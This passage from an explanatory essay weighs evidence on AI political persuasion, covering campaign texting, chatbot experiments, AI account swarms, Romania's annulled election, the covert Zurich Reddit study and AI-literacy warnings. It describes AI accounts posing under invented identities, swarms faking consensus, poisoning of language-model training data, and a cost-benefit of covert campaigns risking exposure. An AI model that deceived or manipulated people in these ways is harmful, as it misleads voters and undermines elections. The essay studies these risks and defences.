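Most people don't reply to campaign texts. Another company, Vector Political, told Javaid that it had sent 2.5 million texts and had between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations, or about one for every hundred texts. It also said that 5% to 10% of people respond. Both figures could be right if it texts the same people several times. Between 10% and 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. If the tram campaign texted 100,000 voters and had the 1.7% response rate that Tadepalli reports for one campaign, it would get 1,700 replies. If 15% of those became long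 conversations, and each raised the voter's chance of support by 15 percentage points, the campaign would gain about 38 supporters.

The companies' figures measure replies and don't show how many people changed their vote. The companies also have an interest in making the figures sound impressive. Campaigns can also use texts to get supporters to the polls, but Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that ordinary texts have only a small effect.

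Another approach is to influence the chatbots that voters already consult. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) quotes Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that encourages liberals to run for office, as saying that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. That claim is partly a sales pitch, because Haines's team built a system for this purpose. Still, the approach would avoid a problem with Kalla's covert chatbot, which had to wait for politics to come up during its eight-week trial. Campaigns wouldn't have to wait in this case, because a voter who asks about a candidate has already raised the subject.

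### The missing effects

Tadepalli argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuaders, the results should be visible by now. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of that and lost heavily. Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have gained support late in the campaign and done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

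The election result is weaker evidence than it appears. Republicans spent about $150 million more than Democrats on AI-generated ads. At $200 per vote, the figure Hewitt and colleagues assumed for ordinary advertising, that would gain about 750,000 votes, or less than 1% of the vote in an election with more than 100 million voters. A four-point polling error could easily hide an effect of that size. Ads that persuaded people before the final polls would also have changed those polls. Finally, the money went to ads, whereas the strongest laboratory results come from conversations.

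Tadepalli's evidence on response rates is more convincing. It fits his explanation that the gap exists because experiments recruit people who are willing to listen and tend to trust the AI.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar but less confident conclusion. Linch guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional, and gives more weight to the lack of visible effects than to the experiments. Overall ability includes building relationships, attracting attention and inventing ideologies, as well as arguing in a chat. An AI might be better than a champion debater in a ten-minute conversation but worse than a good salesperson at selling.

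Linch also suggests that experiments may understate the danger because researchers face ethical limits on how far they can let an AI deceive people, while someone attempting serious manipulation would not be bound by those limits. So although experiments probably overstate how easily an AI can get people's attention, they probably understate what an unscrupulous persuader could do with it.

Simon argues that it is hard to get people's attention and hard to change the minds of those who already hold a view. Experiments offer less support for the second claim, since chatbots often had their largest effects on people who initially disagreed. Simon expects both obstacles to limit helpful persuasion too, such as getting people to quit smoking.

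### Coordinated accounts that adapt

An AI that can't persuade many people in private conversations might instead change what they think everyone else believes. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and work together towards a goal. Such accounts could post different things in different communities, respond to what people say and operate with little human supervision.

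They start by observing that people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Agreement among many people is good evidence if they reached their views separately. A thousand accounts run by one operator provide no more evidence than a single account, but readers can't tell that one operator runs them all. A swarm could therefore make an opinion look widely shared, and people who believed it was might repeat it and make the agreement partly real.

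Such an operator could use the accounts to try many versions of a message, see which drew a response and continue with those, instead of waiting for a post to go viral by luck. This combines two methods discussed earlier, faking popularity and correcting course from feedback, neither of which needs a long-range forecast. Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency's poor results as an example of the limits of older operations, which needed people to write posts and were slow to adjust.

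The evidence so far supports parts of this argument. AI can write credible propaganda, and chatbots can change opinions in experiments. Schroeder and colleagues also describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, whose sites duplicate articles across hundreds of web addresses and attract few human readers. They infer that its purpose is to get its claims into language models' training data. But they present the wider harms as conditional and give no example of an AI swarm measurably changing a population's views.

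Faking agreement might work less well than feared. Better songs tended to recover in the false-popularity experiments, although party positions on new issues showed no sign of correction. Those experiments mostly tested a false start or natural early choices, whereas a swarm could keep adding support. They don't show how long continuous fakery would keep working.

Social media feedback also measures the wrong thing for many purposes. A post about the tram may attract replies because it persuades people or because it infuriates them, so a swarm that kept the posts with the most replies could become very good at starting arguments while losing votes. That would suit an operator who wants people to quarrel, but one who wants the tram built would need to find out how people intend to vote.

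Coordination creates another risk for the operator. The earlier calculations showed that luck averages out over thousands of independent attempts, but accounts under common control are not independent, because a platform that discovers the connection can remove them together. For example, Jackson and Hendrix mention that X took down a network of 200,000 accounts.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that users may turn to news outlets they trust, and that platforms have a commercial reason to act if fake accounts drive people away. But they add that fake activity can also increase the figures platforms show advertisers. The researchers therefore want outside audits and continuous monitoring for suspicious coordination, though they expect attackers to adapt to whatever detectors look for.

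### Backlash from individuals and from the public

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, found no evidence that people hold their original view more strongly after seeing information that conflicts with it. In three survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, they randomly gave people information that conflicted with some participants' views. They found no backlash even in conditions where theories predict it. If backlash were common, a persuader could easily misjudge even the direction of a message's effect.

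This kind of experiment compares groups, so a few individuals may still have moved away from the position the message argued for. But the result agrees with how opponents responded in the chatbot experiments, so someone sending an ordinary political message can be fairly confident that it won't drive most opponents further away.

The wider public can react differently, because it may object to the campaign itself. Courts, journalists, platforms and rival politicians can also respond, even if the campaign hasn't persuaded them of anything.

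Romania's presidential election shows how far such a reaction can go. The far-right independent Călin Georgescu came first with 23% of the vote in the first round on 24 November 2024. Polls a few weeks earlier had put him in single digits, and he had declared no campaign spending, but his videos had spread widely on TikTok. Intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified on 4 December described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. They also described payments of $381,000 from one user to accounts promoting Georgescu.

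Two days later, just before the second round, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election. It ruled that opaque online campaigning and undeclared funding had compromised the whole process. In March 2025, election authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. In May, the nationalist George Simion, who had Georgescu's support, won 41% in the first round but lost the second to Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, by 54% to 46%.

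The surge on TikTok doesn't show how many votes the coordinated accounts won. Many Romanians were angry with the main parties, and some of the attention may have been genuine. The source of the promotion is also disputed. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that tax officials had traced one influencer campaign that helped Georgescu to payments by the National Liberal Party, which was backing a different candidate. If so, the party paid for a campaign that helped a rival, which it almost certainly didn't intend.

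The public reaction was also hard to interpret. Georgescu and Simion together won about 37% in the annulled first round, and Simion alone won 41% in the new one six months later. Supporters angered by the annulment may have helped him, but he also faced different opponents. The operation failed if its aim was to make Georgescu president, whatever its effect on his vote. But a persuader who only wanted Romanians to distrust their elections may have been satisfied with the annulment. That aim required much less foresight, because almost any dramatic outcome would have served it.

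The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum provoked a smaller backlash. People who post there can award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract the researchers wrote during the experiment, reports that AI replies tailored to the poster's inferred characteristics earned deltas 18% of the time, untailored AI replies 17%, and replies from a model trained on the forum's successful comments 9%. The rate for human users was 3%.

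The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply, so the comparison that found a small gap between tailored and untailored replies is fair. The comparison with humans is unfair because the AI skipped posts that required recent knowledge, and the human replies included casual remarks from people making little effort. The researchers also discarded more than half of the 1,061 posts they had answered, because those posts were later deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high.

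The accounts also used false identities, which Linch says included a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse survivors and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks the deception makes it more realistic, since someone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would lie too. Because of the deception, the deltas may reflect trust in invented experiences as much as good arguments.

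According to the abstract, no user complained during the experiment that AI had written the comments. The backlash came after the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment. The moderators informed users in April 2025 and complained formally to the university. Reddit threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The university said its ethics committee had told the researchers beforehand that the project was exceptionally challenging and that they should follow the platform's rules.

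A persuader could have guessed that users would be angry if they found out about the experiment, even without knowing what Reddit or the university would do. But it was uncertain whether users would find out. These researchers revealed the experiment themselves, as planned, while a propagandist would have kept it secret.

### How opponents and audiences adapt

A successful campaign method can stop working when rivals copy it, because they may cancel its advantage and exhaust the audience's patience. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told Javaid that political texts were effective until campaigns sent too many of them. One voter in Ohio said she received up to five a day.

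Laws in California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message if they are texting with a virtual assistant. That alone may not weaken persuasion much, since Chen and colleagues found their chatbot equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human. Warning people about the motives behind the chatbot seems to weaken persuasion more.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning on 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot, some participants read a short text explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present only one side of an issue. The first experiment covered housing policy and the second 15 political topics. In both, the chatbot generally argued against the participant's existing view.

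Participants without a warning moved an average of 8.4 points towards the chatbot's side (uncertainty range 0.5 to 16.3). The warnings cut this movement by about 48% (range 37% to 60%). Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no clear difference. The warnings also didn't significantly reduce trust in AI generally, so people seem to have become more careful about this kind of conversation without dismissing AI altogether.

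Participants read the warning just before talking to the chatbot, so it was easy to remember. Someone who learned the same lesson at school might not think of it when a friendly assistant brought up the tram. A manipulator has no reason to provide the warning, so a platform, school or government would have to, and even then about half the effect would remain.

A persuader can prepare for this by testing its messages on people who have read the warning. If the warning halves the effect, the tram campaign needs about twice as many conversations to win the same number of supporters. The test can't show when a platform will introduce warnings or whether a rival will build its own campaign around them. But the tram campaign can keep measuring and adjust if either happens, as long as it finds out before the vote.

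Exposure is harder to prepare for, because a scandal can undo earlier gains. Suppose a covert tram campaign gains half a point, but loses two points if a newspaper discovers it. The campaign benefits on average only if the chance of discovery is below one in four. It could estimate the two-point loss by showing sample voters a mock news story, but that wouldn't account for anything a court or platform might do. The chance of discovery is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many covert campaigns were never exposed.
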